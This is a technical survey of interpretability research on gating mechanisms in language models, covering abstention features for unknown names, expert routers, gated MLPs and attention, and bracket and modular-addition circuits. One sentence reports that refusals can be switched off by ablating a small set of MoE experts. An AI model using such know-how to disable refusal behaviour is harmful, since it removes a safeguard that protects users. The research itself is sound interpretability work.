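Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat these interventions. They can apply the methods to open models with tools such as the library *circuit-tracer*. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have published replications and extensions of attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. The most thorough test of the known-name gate in open models concerns the features that Ferrando and colleagues found.

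Che and Li (2026) reproduced the steering result in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. On 400 questions about unknown names, steering raised abstention in Gemma 2 2B from 33 to 79 percent. But the added vector is about twice as long as the residual vector and pushes the feature far beyond its values on real text. When Che and Li instead set the feature to a high but natural value at the name's last token, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the extreme value at that one token raised abstention by 12 points. Much of the 46-point effect therefore seems to depend on also changing the tokens after the name, where the added vector might promote an apology without any judgement about the name.

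Che and Li then paired each question about a known name with one about an unknown name and swapped the natural values within each pair. They did the same with a direction, the difference between the average activations for unknown and known names. The table gives the effect as a share of the normal difference in abstention between the two kinds of question.

| Signal swapped | Unknown-name value into known-name question | Known-name value into unknown-name question |
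|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

With only 148 question pairs for Gemma, none of the effects in the first two rows is clearly different from zero. The single features therefore carry little of the signal, though a broader direction carries more.

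If familiarity switches off a default to abstain, a swap that removes the familiar signal from a known name should restore the default, and one that adds the signal to an unknown name should switch the default off. In Llama, only removing the signal has a large effect, while in Gemma, adding it has the larger effect. These results may underestimate the direction's role, because Che and Li edited a single token and later components may compensate.

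They also tested whether the known-name feature helps Gemma retrieve facts. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher on average when a question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual vector from the common name to the alias recovered almost all of this advantage, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none. This is fairly strong evidence that the feature reflects familiarity but is not the main route to the facts.

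Detecting from a model's activations that a name is unfamiliar seems easier than showing how the model uses that information. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) separated known from made-up athletes in four sizes of the Polish Bielik model by how dispersed the activations were for each name, with an AUC between 0.946 and 0.984. But according to Che and Li, Galeone and colleagues (2026) found that the direction that detects made-up names can differ from the one that controls refusal.

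Models may also have information about their errors that the gate doesn't use. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict when a model would fail to give the right answer, either by getting it wrong or by abstaining. On one set of questions, probes on a Llama model's activations beat the best prediction from the prompt alone by 24.9 points. When all the questions on which the model had abstained were removed, the probes still beat it by 20.8 points. The activations therefore distinguished right from wrong answers even when the model answered instead of abstaining, as Claude did with Karpathy.

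## Gates built into the architecture: expert routers, gated MLPs and gated attention

Researchers had to search for most of the gates described so far, and they often disagreed about where a gate was or whether it was a gate at all. Engineers build other gates into the architecture, so their locations are known, but training still determines what opens them and how much the output depends on them.

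### How an expert router works

In each layer of an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through the same MLP. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a small learned router that chooses a few of them for each token. Some designs add a shared expert that processes every token (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, 2026).

The router is usually a single matrix W_r with one row per expert. For a residual vector x, it computes

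r = W_r x

g_e = exp(r_e) / Σ exp(r_f), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

y = Σ g_e E_e(x), summed over the same k experts

Here r_e is the score of expert e, g_e is its weight and E_e(x) is its output. (Some models apply the softmax to all the experts before choosing, so the chosen weights add up to less than 1.)

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 0.99, 1 and −1, and k is 2. The router chooses the first and third experts, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the second expert's score rises to 1.01, it replaces the third, with a weight of about 0.27. Such a small change in score would barely alter an attention head's weights, but here it changes one of the two MLPs that process the token.

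Even this simple gate does not have unique weights. Adding the same vector v to every row of W_r adds v · x to every score, which changes neither the ranking nor the softmax. Only the differences between rows matter, so one row by itself doesn't show what its expert responds to.

Routers also tend to overuse a few experts, so developers often add a training penalty for uneven use. A router's choices may therefore partly reflect the need to balance use across experts. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) trained small models on clearly separate kinds of text and compared learned routers with one that assigned experts by kind of text. The preset router performed better than every learned router tested.

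### What routers respond to

A 2024 study of the OpenMoE model concluded that routing depends mainly on the current token and hardly on context. In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) tested this on a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts per layer. They collected 851 complete answers to one prompt, a request for a sorting function in C, and compared the experts chosen at matching positions in programs that compiled to the same instructions.

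Where two programs had the same token, about six of the eight experts the model used were the same on average. Where the tokens differed, between two and three were the same, compared with an average of 0.25 for random choices. The difference was greatest in the first layer. In the middle layers, the overlap fell for identical tokens and rose for different ones, so context mattered more there, but identical tokens still shared more experts than different ones in every layer.

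All these programs answered the same prompt, which probably made their contexts unusually similar. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the experts used for the word "bank" in a phrase about a river and in one about finance. At the first routing step, only 14 percent of the experts used for either were used for both. That is a single pair of phrases in a purpose-built model, but *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning models, whose choice of experts differed by task and problem even when they were about to produce the same token.

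*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) attributes such results to the router's linearity. Because the router is linear, similar residual vectors must get similar scores, and they did in the five models examined. Very different vectors sometimes got similar scores too, so similarity between vectors isn't necessary for similar expert use, although the paper calls it both necessary and sufficient. To find out what opens a router's gate, we need to know what the residual stream represents at that layer, and that is just as hard to determine in a model without experts.

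Studies also disagree about whether each expert has a recognisable speciality. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model describe each expert from the 20 passages where that expert wrote most strongly to the residual stream. A second model then used the description to recognise other such passages. For most experts, it achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. They conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

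*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It used SAE features to predict when a router would choose each expert. The 20 most predictive features for each expert were then sorted by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single speciality, its features should all fall into one cluster, while random features would fall into about 17. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer. One expert responded both to a type of C programming instruction and to herbs and spices.

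Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test passages. Herbst and colleagues mixed the passages with the strongest activity with an equal number of negative examples, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would get 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used more ordinary passages, only 15 percent of them positive, where the same scorer would get 0.26. On this second test, Lasy and colleagues' descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, while descriptions made with Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 and 0.31. An expert may have one obvious function where it is most active and many unrelated ones elsewhere. The second test better shows what opens the gate because it covers more of the cases in which the gate is open, but a score of 0.49 means the descriptions leave much of the gate's behavior unexplained.

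Some experts are used on almost every kind of input. Wang, Xu and colleagues (*The Illusion of Specialization*, 2026) found that a small group of experts received most of the routing weight in every subject of a broad exam benchmark, in all three models they tested. In the sorting programs, one expert in layer 14 was active at 67 percent of positions.

### Forcing tokens onto other experts

A router might sort tokens neatly even if the experts were nearly interchangeable, so researchers also need to test whether its choices affect the output. In one test, Herbst and colleagues wrote sentences to suit an expert's description. Using direct logit attribution, they found that the expert was usually among the eight in its layer that added most to the expected word's logit. They describe this test as causal, but it involves no intervention.

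In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) intervened on the routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each layer, they found the expert that the router most often ranked first for a group of related tokens. They then added a fixed amount to that expert's score while the model processed other text. As a control, they did the same with random experts.

One experiment used the colon. In Python code, a colon can introduce a type, as in "total: int", whereas in clock times it separates hours from minutes. When the researchers forced the colon in code onto the experts for clock times, the model wrote strings of digits instead of types. The effect depended on how many of the 12 generated tokens they steered:

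| Steps with forced experts | Share of digits in the text |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| First token only | 21% |
| First four tokens | 60% |
| All except the first four | 41% |
| All | 79% |

Forcing a few steps has a large effect, probably because each digit makes another digit more likely. With random experts, the share was only 2 percent.

Forcing a topic had much less effect on the text. Athmaram and colleagues used Chinese words to find the experts for religion, then promoted those experts on neutral English prompts. English religious words became about seven times as likely as with random experts, but their probability was still below 1 percent. Money words became 3.6 times as likely as with random experts, but their share of the generated text did not rise. Of nine topics, only religion and money had strong effects. Promoting the experts for nature made nature words less likely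 and religious words more likely.

The intervention also raises the weight of the router's top-ranked expert from its usual value of about 0.42 to about 0.96. When the researchers set the weight to 0.42, the religion experts still made religious words 3.45 times as probable as in the unmodified model. But the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 9.8, and the effect on a second list of religious words could have been chance. At a weight of 0.125, an equal share for each of the eight experts, the religion experts had no effect. Random experts had no such effect at any weight, so it matters which expert is active.

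These tests of sufficiency do not show whether the model needs these experts when it writes about religion. Researchers test necessity by removing experts, and the results depend on the text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b. The model's loss rose by less than 10 percent on prompts but substantially on generated answers. Lasy and colleagues also cite Fayyaz and colleagues (2026), who could switch refusals on and off by ablating a small set of experts. Those experts therefore take part in refusal, though they may also do many other things.

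### The gate inside an MLP

Many current models, with or without experts, also have a gate on every MLP neuron. In the common SwiGLU design, neuron j has gate weights gⱼ, input weights uⱼ and output weights dⱼ:

hⱼ = Swish(gⱼ · x) × (uⱼ · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

output = Σⱼ hⱼ dⱼ

Swish(4) is about 3.93, Swish(−4) is about −0.07 and Swish(−1) is about −0.27. The gate is therefore nearly closed for strongly negative inputs, grows without limit for positive ones, and multiplies the signal by a small negative number for mildly negative ones.

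Even when the gate is fully open, uⱼ · x can be positive or negative, so the neuron can push the residual stream along dⱼ or against it. For example, a neuron whose gate opens for French text might promote a set of words in one French sentence and suppress the same words in another, depending on the sign of uⱼ · x. We can't predict which will happen just from knowing what opens the gate.

The formula also limits what can be learned from the weights alone. Reversing the signs of both uⱼ and dⱼ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, as does doubling one and halving the other. A researcher who multiplies dⱼ by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the neuron promotes may therefore be looking at the tokens it usually suppresses. The gate weights are more constrained because Swish is nonlinear, so doubling gⱼ changes more than the size of the output.

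Herbst and colleagues tested how easily these neurons can be interpreted, using 58 concepts and 12 models. They trained classifiers to recognise each concept from 1 to 64 neurons. In MoE models, the classifiers often worked nearly as well with one neuron as with many, while in ordinary MLPs they usually needed more. The researchers conclude that sparse routing encourages neurons with a single meaning.

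However, the comparison favours experts. For an MoE model, Herbst and colleagues picked the best result across all experts and layers, which gave them many more sets of neurons to choose from. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. Finally, the classifiers used hⱼ, the product of the two signals, so they cannot show whether the gate weights or the input weights detect the concept.

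### Attention sinks and gated attention

Ordinary attention heads cannot switch off their attention, because their attention weights must sum to one. When there is nothing useful to copy, many heads use the first token, which every later position can attend to, as an attention sink. They put most of their attention on it but copy very little from it.

Suppose that a head copies a vector of length 0.1 from the first token and vectors of length 2 from all others. With 95 percent of its attention on the first token, its output has a length of at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2, or about 0.2. If another token's key matches the query well enough to take nearly all of the attention, the length rises to nearly 2. The first token, the attention sink, therefore works as an "off" state that the model learned without anyone designing it.

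A head that attends mostly to the first token can still be useful. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) followed such heads through the training of OLMoE. Between 419 and 838 billion training tokens, their attention to the first token rose from about 30 to about 187 times their attention to a random position. At both points, setting their outputs to zero lowered accuracy by about 6 standard deviations more than removing random heads did. If the heads had always been off, removing them should have had no effect. They may switch on for some texts, or later layers may rely on the small, constant signal they copy from the first token. Replacing their outputs with an average instead of zero would help distinguish these explanations, because it would preserve a constant signal.

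Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads an explicit gate. In a simple form,

output(i) = σ(w · xᵢ) × Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV xⱼ

where σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1 and w is a learned vector for each head. When the gate is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, wherever it attends. The gate's value depends on the current token, unlike the fixed gates that Nam and colleagues added to finished models as a measuring tool.

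Qiu and colleagues trained many variants of dense and MoE models and found that a gate in this position consistently improved performance and greatly reduced attention sinks. The reduction in sinks supports the explanation that heads use them because they lack a way to switch off, since the gate provides one. The better performance is weaker evidence, because the gate also makes the path from values to output nonlinear, which Qiu and colleagues consider one reason for the improvement.

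### Directional Routing

Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, added a gate that removes only part of a head's output. Each head has four learned directions d₁ to d₄ of length 1, and a router sets a weight rₖ between 0 and 1 for each:

new output = o − Σₖ rₖ (o · dₖ) dₖ

A weight of 0 leaves the output o unchanged along that direction, and a weight of 1 removes o's whole component along it. All heads in a layer share one router, which is a small MLP. Its input is the average of the residual vectors over the whole sequence, so the weights are the same at every position.

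Taylor trained one model of this kind, with 433 million parameters, and tested its ability to continue repeated sequences:

| Intervention | Induction accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.4% |
| All routing weights set to 0 | 0.0% |
| Three induction heads removed | 92.5% |
| Control heads removed | 86.6% |

Taylor concludes that the routing is irreplaceable while individual heads are interchangeable. But the comparison is uneven, because setting the weights to 0 changes the output of all 144 heads at once, while the other tests remove only a few. Removing the control heads also did more damage than removing the supposed induction heads, so Taylor may not have identified the heads that matter most.

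A weight of 0 is also far from normal for this model. The average weight was between 0.51 and 0.67 in every layer, so later layers had learned to work with outputs from which these directions were partly removed. In Taylor's test of "The capital of France is", the logit of "Paris" was 4.73 with the normal weights, 4.10 with all weights at 0.5, and −6.21 with all weights at 0. This answer therefore depends on removing something from the heads' outputs, but depends little on the particular weights the router assigns for this prompt.

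On ordinary text, the router's choices seem to matter much more. With the best constant weight, perplexity (e to the power of the loss) rose from 15.0 to 3,575, an increase of about 5.5 in the loss. Yet Taylor reports that disabling the routing in all layers increases the loss by only 3.87. Setting every weight to 0 is a constant setting, so the best constant setting cannot do worse than that on the same text. Unless the two tests used different texts, at least one figure must be wrong. Repeating the induction test with constant weights would show whether induction needs a gate that responds to the input or only a fixed filter.

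The gate in layer 9, the most important layer, looks more like a fixed filter. Disabling its routing raised perplexity to 57.6, more than in any other layer, but its routing weights varied least between code, mathematics and prose. Swapping the weights for code and prose raised the loss by less than 0.2 in the late layers, compared with 5.5 in the early layers.

The model's perplexity was 31 to 56 percent lower than a similar model's without routing, but the model did better on only one of seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Part of the perplexity gain may be an artefact. In Taylor's formula, the router's average includes tokens that come after the position where the model is predicting. Unless the code excludes them, the router can pass on information about the tokens the model has to predict. The benefit was largest at the first ten positions, where most of the text is still to come, and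 a version with separate routing for each token did worse in a smaller model. Both results fit this explanation, though Taylor attributes the first to the loss of detail in averaging and suggests that the second reflects a harder training problem.

Taylor's interventions test the trained model directly, so they can show that this particular model came to depend on its routing mechanism. Taylor acknowledges that the results come from a single training run per model and cover only two kinds of circuit. One run can't establish how often training would produce the same dependence, or that head-level analysis is misguided in ordinary Transformers.

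### A circuit search that failed in a mixture-of-experts model

Expert routers may also make it harder to find circuits elsewhere in a model. Xu looked for groups of attention heads that are active together, without choosing a behaviour in advance. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded whether each head's largest attention weight was above or below that head's median, then clustered heads whose records were related. Xu then set a cluster's outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of heads.

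This worked in two dense models (models without experts), Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. In OLMoE, the clusters found on natural text were unrelated to known types of attention head. Xu suspected that different experts produced different attention patterns, so Xu sorted the texts into four groups by their routing and searched again. In one group of 637 texts, the clusters matched the known types better than in any of ten random splits. But removing the best cluster improved the model's predictions.

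| Model, natural text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in accuracy | Change in correct token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 10 | +1.44 | −17.4 points | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B | 9 | +0.05 | −6.8 points | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, group of 637 texts | 22 | −0.65 | −1.7 points | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | +1.2 points | +0.24 |

Xu counts the OLMoE result as a failure on every measure. But the correct token's logit fell in the group where the cluster was found, which Xu's own criteria treat as damage. This measure can mislead, because the loss also depends on the other logits:

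loss = log Σ exp(all logits) − logit of the correct token

In Pythia, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05, so the first term of the loss fell by 2.95. Most of the drop was therefore a general lowering of the logits, which has little effect on the model's predictions. Xu takes the small change in loss as a sign that later layers make up for the missing heads, but the figures can be explained without that. The fall in accuracy is better evidence for a circuit in Pythia, because it was well outside the range for random heads. In OLMoE, the accuracy change was within the range for random heads and the loss improved, so Xu is right that the search did not find a useful circuit there.

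Whether the experts cause this is less clear. Removing random heads also slightly lowered the loss on natural text in both dense models, so improvement after zero ablation is not unique to MoE models. The OLMoE cluster was larger and more scattered than the dense models' natural-text clusters, with heads in eight layers. Xu tested only one MoE model and one way of grouping texts by their routing, and does not claim that MoE models in general lack circuits.

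## Equal accuracy from different mechanisms: bracket matching and modular addition

Two networks can compute the same answers in different ways. Tests on the 20 retrained gating networks suggested this, although some of the patching tests may have failed for another reason. Bracket matching and modular addition are clearer cases because researchers have derived more than one algorithm for each task and can check which one a trained network resembles.

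### Balanced brackets and the stack

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and the pairs do not cross. "[()]" is balanced, but "([)]" is not. A programmer would check this with a stack, a list in which items go on and come off at the same end. The program puts each opening bracket on the stack and removes it when its partner arrives, so the top item is always the last unmatched opening bracket. Its type determines which closing bracket may come next.

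An attention head could do the same by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket and copying its type, which would make it a learned gate. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such stack-like attention in 2020, and Yao and colleagues later supported it with a mathematical analysis. Wen, Liu and colleagues examined whether a network has to work this way in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023).

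They analysed Transformers with two layers and assumed that the first layer gives each bracket a vector e that depends only on its type and depth (how many brackets are open at that point). Suppose that a matched pair leaves a remainder r in the output of the second layer's head, and that the rest of the string contributes v. With β copies of the pair, the total is v + βr. Layer normalisation rescales this to a fixed length, so as β grows, the result approaches the direction of r. The network then loses v, its only record of the last unmatched bracket. To be right on strings of any length, it needs r = 0:

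exp(score of opening bracket) V e(open) + exp(score of closing bracket) V e(close) = 0

Here V is the head's value matrix. The equation has to hold whichever closing bracket is doing the attending, which is only possible if the difference between the two scores is always the same. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition:

(e(c₁) − e(c₂))ᵀ W_QK (e(open) − e(close)) = 0

for every matching pair and any two closing brackets c₁ and c₂. They prove that it is necessary if every bracket contributes something to the output. It is also sufficient in a network they construct, which has a large MLP in the second layer. If a network is only nearly optimal on strings of length N, the remainder need not be 0, but its upper limit shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

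The balance condition barely constrains where the head attends. If W_QK is zero, the condition holds and the head attends equally to every token, so the cancellation has to come from the values. In the invented example below, r stands for a round bracket, s for a square one, and the number for the depth.

| Token | Contribution | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|
| ( | r₁ | r₁ |
| [ | s₂ | r₁ + s₂ |
| ] | −s₂ | r₁ |
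| [ | s₂ | r₁ + s₂ |
| ( | r₃ | r₁ + s₂ + r₃ |
| ) | −r₃ | r₁ + s₂ |

Uniform attention divides the sum by the number of tokens, and layer normalisation undoes the division. This leaves the two brackets that are still open, and an MLP can pick out the deeper one, s₂, so the next closing bracket must be "]". (A start marker contributes too. Without it, a string and the same string written twice would have the same average.) This network has no gate in its attention, because the attention weights never depend on the brackets.

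### What the trained networks attended to

Wen and colleagues found that training usually did not produce stack-like attention in the second layer of small two-layer Transformers. The networks had one head per layer and were trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a nesting depth of at most 4. All of them chose the right closing bracket at least 97 percent of the time on new strings of this kind. Networks with attention fixed to be uniform scored above 99 percent.

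The patterns also depended on the random starting weights. For each design, Wen and colleagues trained 40 networks, ran them on the same string of 16 brackets and summed the squared differences between the attention weights of pairs of networks. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random attention patterns. When they fixed the first layer to give only each bracket's type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. The large differences therefore seem to depend on leaving the first layer free. Even with that layer fixed, though, the pattern changed with the learning rate and the choice of vectors, and most patterns were not stack-like.

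This is strong evidence that high accuracy does not imply stack-like attention. But the 40 networks did not necessarily use 40 different algorithms, since they may all have relied on approximate cancellation, which allows many attention patterns.

Examining one weight matrix at a time has a similar problem. Wen and colleagues compare a target Transformer of L layers with a wider, randomly weighted one of 4L layers. They prove that, with high probability, the larger network can be pruned, by setting some of its weights to zero, so that it approximates the target. Half of its layers then approximate the target's layers, and the other half pass on their input unchanged. These spare layers can be at any depth, so any single matrix might belong to one. Two pruned networks can therefore share that matrix exactly and compute entirely different functions.

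The proof assumes bounded inputs, limits on the size of the target's weights, ReLU MLPs and a modified layer normalisation that the network can bypass. It also shows only what is possible, since ordinary training does not produce networks by pruning random ones. The theorem is a good reason not to draw conclusions from a single matrix, but it does not apply to methods that follow a signal through several matrices, such as the composition scores described earlier. Wen and colleagues see no conflict between their result and research on whole circuits.

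### Attention weights as explanations

Researchers had debated whether attention explains a model's behavior before anyone studied these networks. Later papers cite 2019 experiments by Jain and Wallace, and by Serrano and Smith, as evidence that models rarely need their particular attention patterns. Wen and colleagues cite Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply from the same year for the view that such problems do not entirely invalidate attention-based explanations.

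*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical argument that different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose a head copies a single number from each of three tokens, and the numbers are 1, 2 and 4. With attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the output is 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.2. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the output is also 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.2, although the most attended token is now the first instead of the second.

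In general, a head of size d can only write in d directions. If there are n tokens, it has n attention weights. Keeping the output the same imposes at most d equations on them, and making them sum to one adds another, which leaves at least

n − d − 1

directions in which the weights can change without any effect on the output. With 128 tokens and a head of size 64, that is 63 directions. The weights must also stay positive, but softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change is allowed. There may be almost no room to change them if the head puts nearly all its attention on one token.

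This result means that other attention weights would give the same output, though anyone who has the model can still read the actual weights directly. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition that the head's own queries and keys must be able to produce any alternative weights. A rough count suggests that this condition makes the ambiguity much smaller. If the keys are fixed, changing a query of size d moves the weights in at most d directions, and these usually don't overlap with the n − d − 1 directions that preserve the output.

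Brunner and colleagues define effective attention as what remains after removing the part of the attention that has no effect on the output. In BERT, an older Google language model with heads of size 64, effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens. Beyond that, the correlation between them falls as the text gets longer. In the middle layers, BERT's heads on average attend most to a marker that separates passages, but this peak disappears in effective attention, so a route inferred from it would be based on attention that doesn't affect the output.

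Effective attention can include negative weights, so its weights are not shares of attention in the usual sense. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes "efficient attention", which is intended to restore identifiability without this drawback.

### Adding on a circle: the clock and the pizza

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained Transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59. In many of these networks, the embeddings of the numbers formed circles:

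E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

The whole number k determines how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. An ordinary clock face has 12 numbers instead of 59, and k is 1.

The first method, the clock, adds the two angles. Nanda and colleagues had already described it in a trained Transformer. It uses the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

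and then compares the result with every possible answer c:

clock logit of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

This is largest when c is the correct sum. The identities require the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by a quantity that depends on b. Attention can do this because the weight on a token can depend on one number while the copied content depends on the other.

The pizza only needs the average of the two embeddings:

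(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average has half the required angle, so the network must double it. It can do so with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t for every t. An MLP with ReLU units (which turn negative inputs into 0) can compute an absolute value as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). With t = w(a + b)/2, this gives approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)), and a version rotated by 45 degrees gives the sine. The result is

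pizza logit of c ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like pizza slices. The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On a 12-hour face, three pairs that add up to 1 give these idealised logits for the correct answer:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 0.97 |
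| 2 + 11 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 + 10 | 1 | 0.26 |

The pizza method works worst for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 5 and 11, so the method cannot distinguish the two pairs, even though the first adds up to 2 and the second to 4. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. With three circles, it was 91.4 percent.

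### How attention strength decides between them

A clock network and a pizza network can both get all 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers right. Their answers are then the same on every input, so Zhong and colleagues measured the logits and how they change with the embeddings.

The first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in E_a and in E_b. A pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses are the same and the measure is 1. A clock multiplies the embeddings, so the responses usually differ. The second measure, distance irrelevance, compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b to how much it varies among all pairs. It is low for a pizza because the difference largely determines the logit.

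| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.33 | 0.85 |

In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the logits for each of three circles, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent. When only one circle was kept, this network failed for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

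Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between these extremes by replacing each attention matrix M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones and α, the attention rate, is between 0 and 1. Low rates mostly led to pizzas and high rates to clocks, with a sharp transition. This makes sense because M can multiply only to the extent that α lets it vary. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that width makes the linear layers more capable but does little for attention, since each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks may also combine the two methods, with a clock on one circle and a pizza on another.

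These results cover only a minority of the networks. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in 34 percent of the one-layer Transformers they trained and in 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later work to analyze in detail.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 (7 × 13) leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below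 91 in both lists is 10.

Since 59 is prime, it cannot be split up like this. But each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the groups differ from circle to circle. Each circle narrows down the answer, and only the correct sum fits well on all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks roughly followed this prediction. When the researchers replaced neurons with fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100 percent across a wide range of training settings.

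The description is general, but it excludes one-layer networks without learned embeddings, which use every possible frequency k, far more than the logarithm. It does not specify how a network combines a and b on each circle. McCracken and colleagues compare the description to a search procedure that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue.

A follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), claims that the two are nearly the same even at this lower level. In Zhong and colleagues' own clock network, it found that two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the inputs to the MLP neurons for the circle it analysed. These inputs formed the same disc as in the pizza network. The researchers conclude that a pure clock does not occur in practice.

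Their data still show a difference between networks with ordinary and constant attention. Some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contained a term that depends on a + b, which is what a clock would compute. The distributions of gradient symmetricity for the two designs were 0.775 apart on a scale where 0 means identical, which they classify in their table as a very strong difference. For distance irrelevance, the gap was 0.21. Neither measure always separated the two designs, so the networks seem better described as mostly pizza, with some clock when attention can vary, than as using either two algorithms or the same one.

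Whether two mechanisms count as different therefore depends on the level of description. By the standard of Méloux and colleagues, clock and pizza are incompatible explanations of how a network combines two numbers on one circle, while the approximate remainder theorem is compatible with both. Finding gates requires the lower level, where clock and pizza differ. Attention in a clock controls how much of one number's signal passes according to the other number, while attention in a pizza with constant attention has no such control.

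### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

One reply to all these results is that networks with different mechanisms should behave differently on inputs unlike those in training. Modular addition has no further inputs to try, but bracket strings can be as long and unusual as a researcher likes. Wen and colleagues tested their networks on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, and accuracy was far from perfect. Networks that violated the balance condition more were less accurate. They also trained networks with a penalty for changing their output when matched brackets were added to the start of a string. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

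The longer test exposed networks whose cancellation was imperfect. But an ideal stack-like network and an ideal uniform one would both answer correctly on strings of any length, so comparing their answers could not distinguish them.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used unfamiliar strings to separate rules. They trained 270 Transformers to classify strings with one type of bracket as true or false. In the training data, each string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore learn to check the nesting or merely to count. All 270 reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of this kind. The test strings had equal numbers but improper nesting, as in the last two rows:

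| String | Nested? | Equal numbers? | Starts with an opening bracket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | true | true | true |
|)) | false | false | true |
|)( | false | true | true |
| )( | false | true | false |

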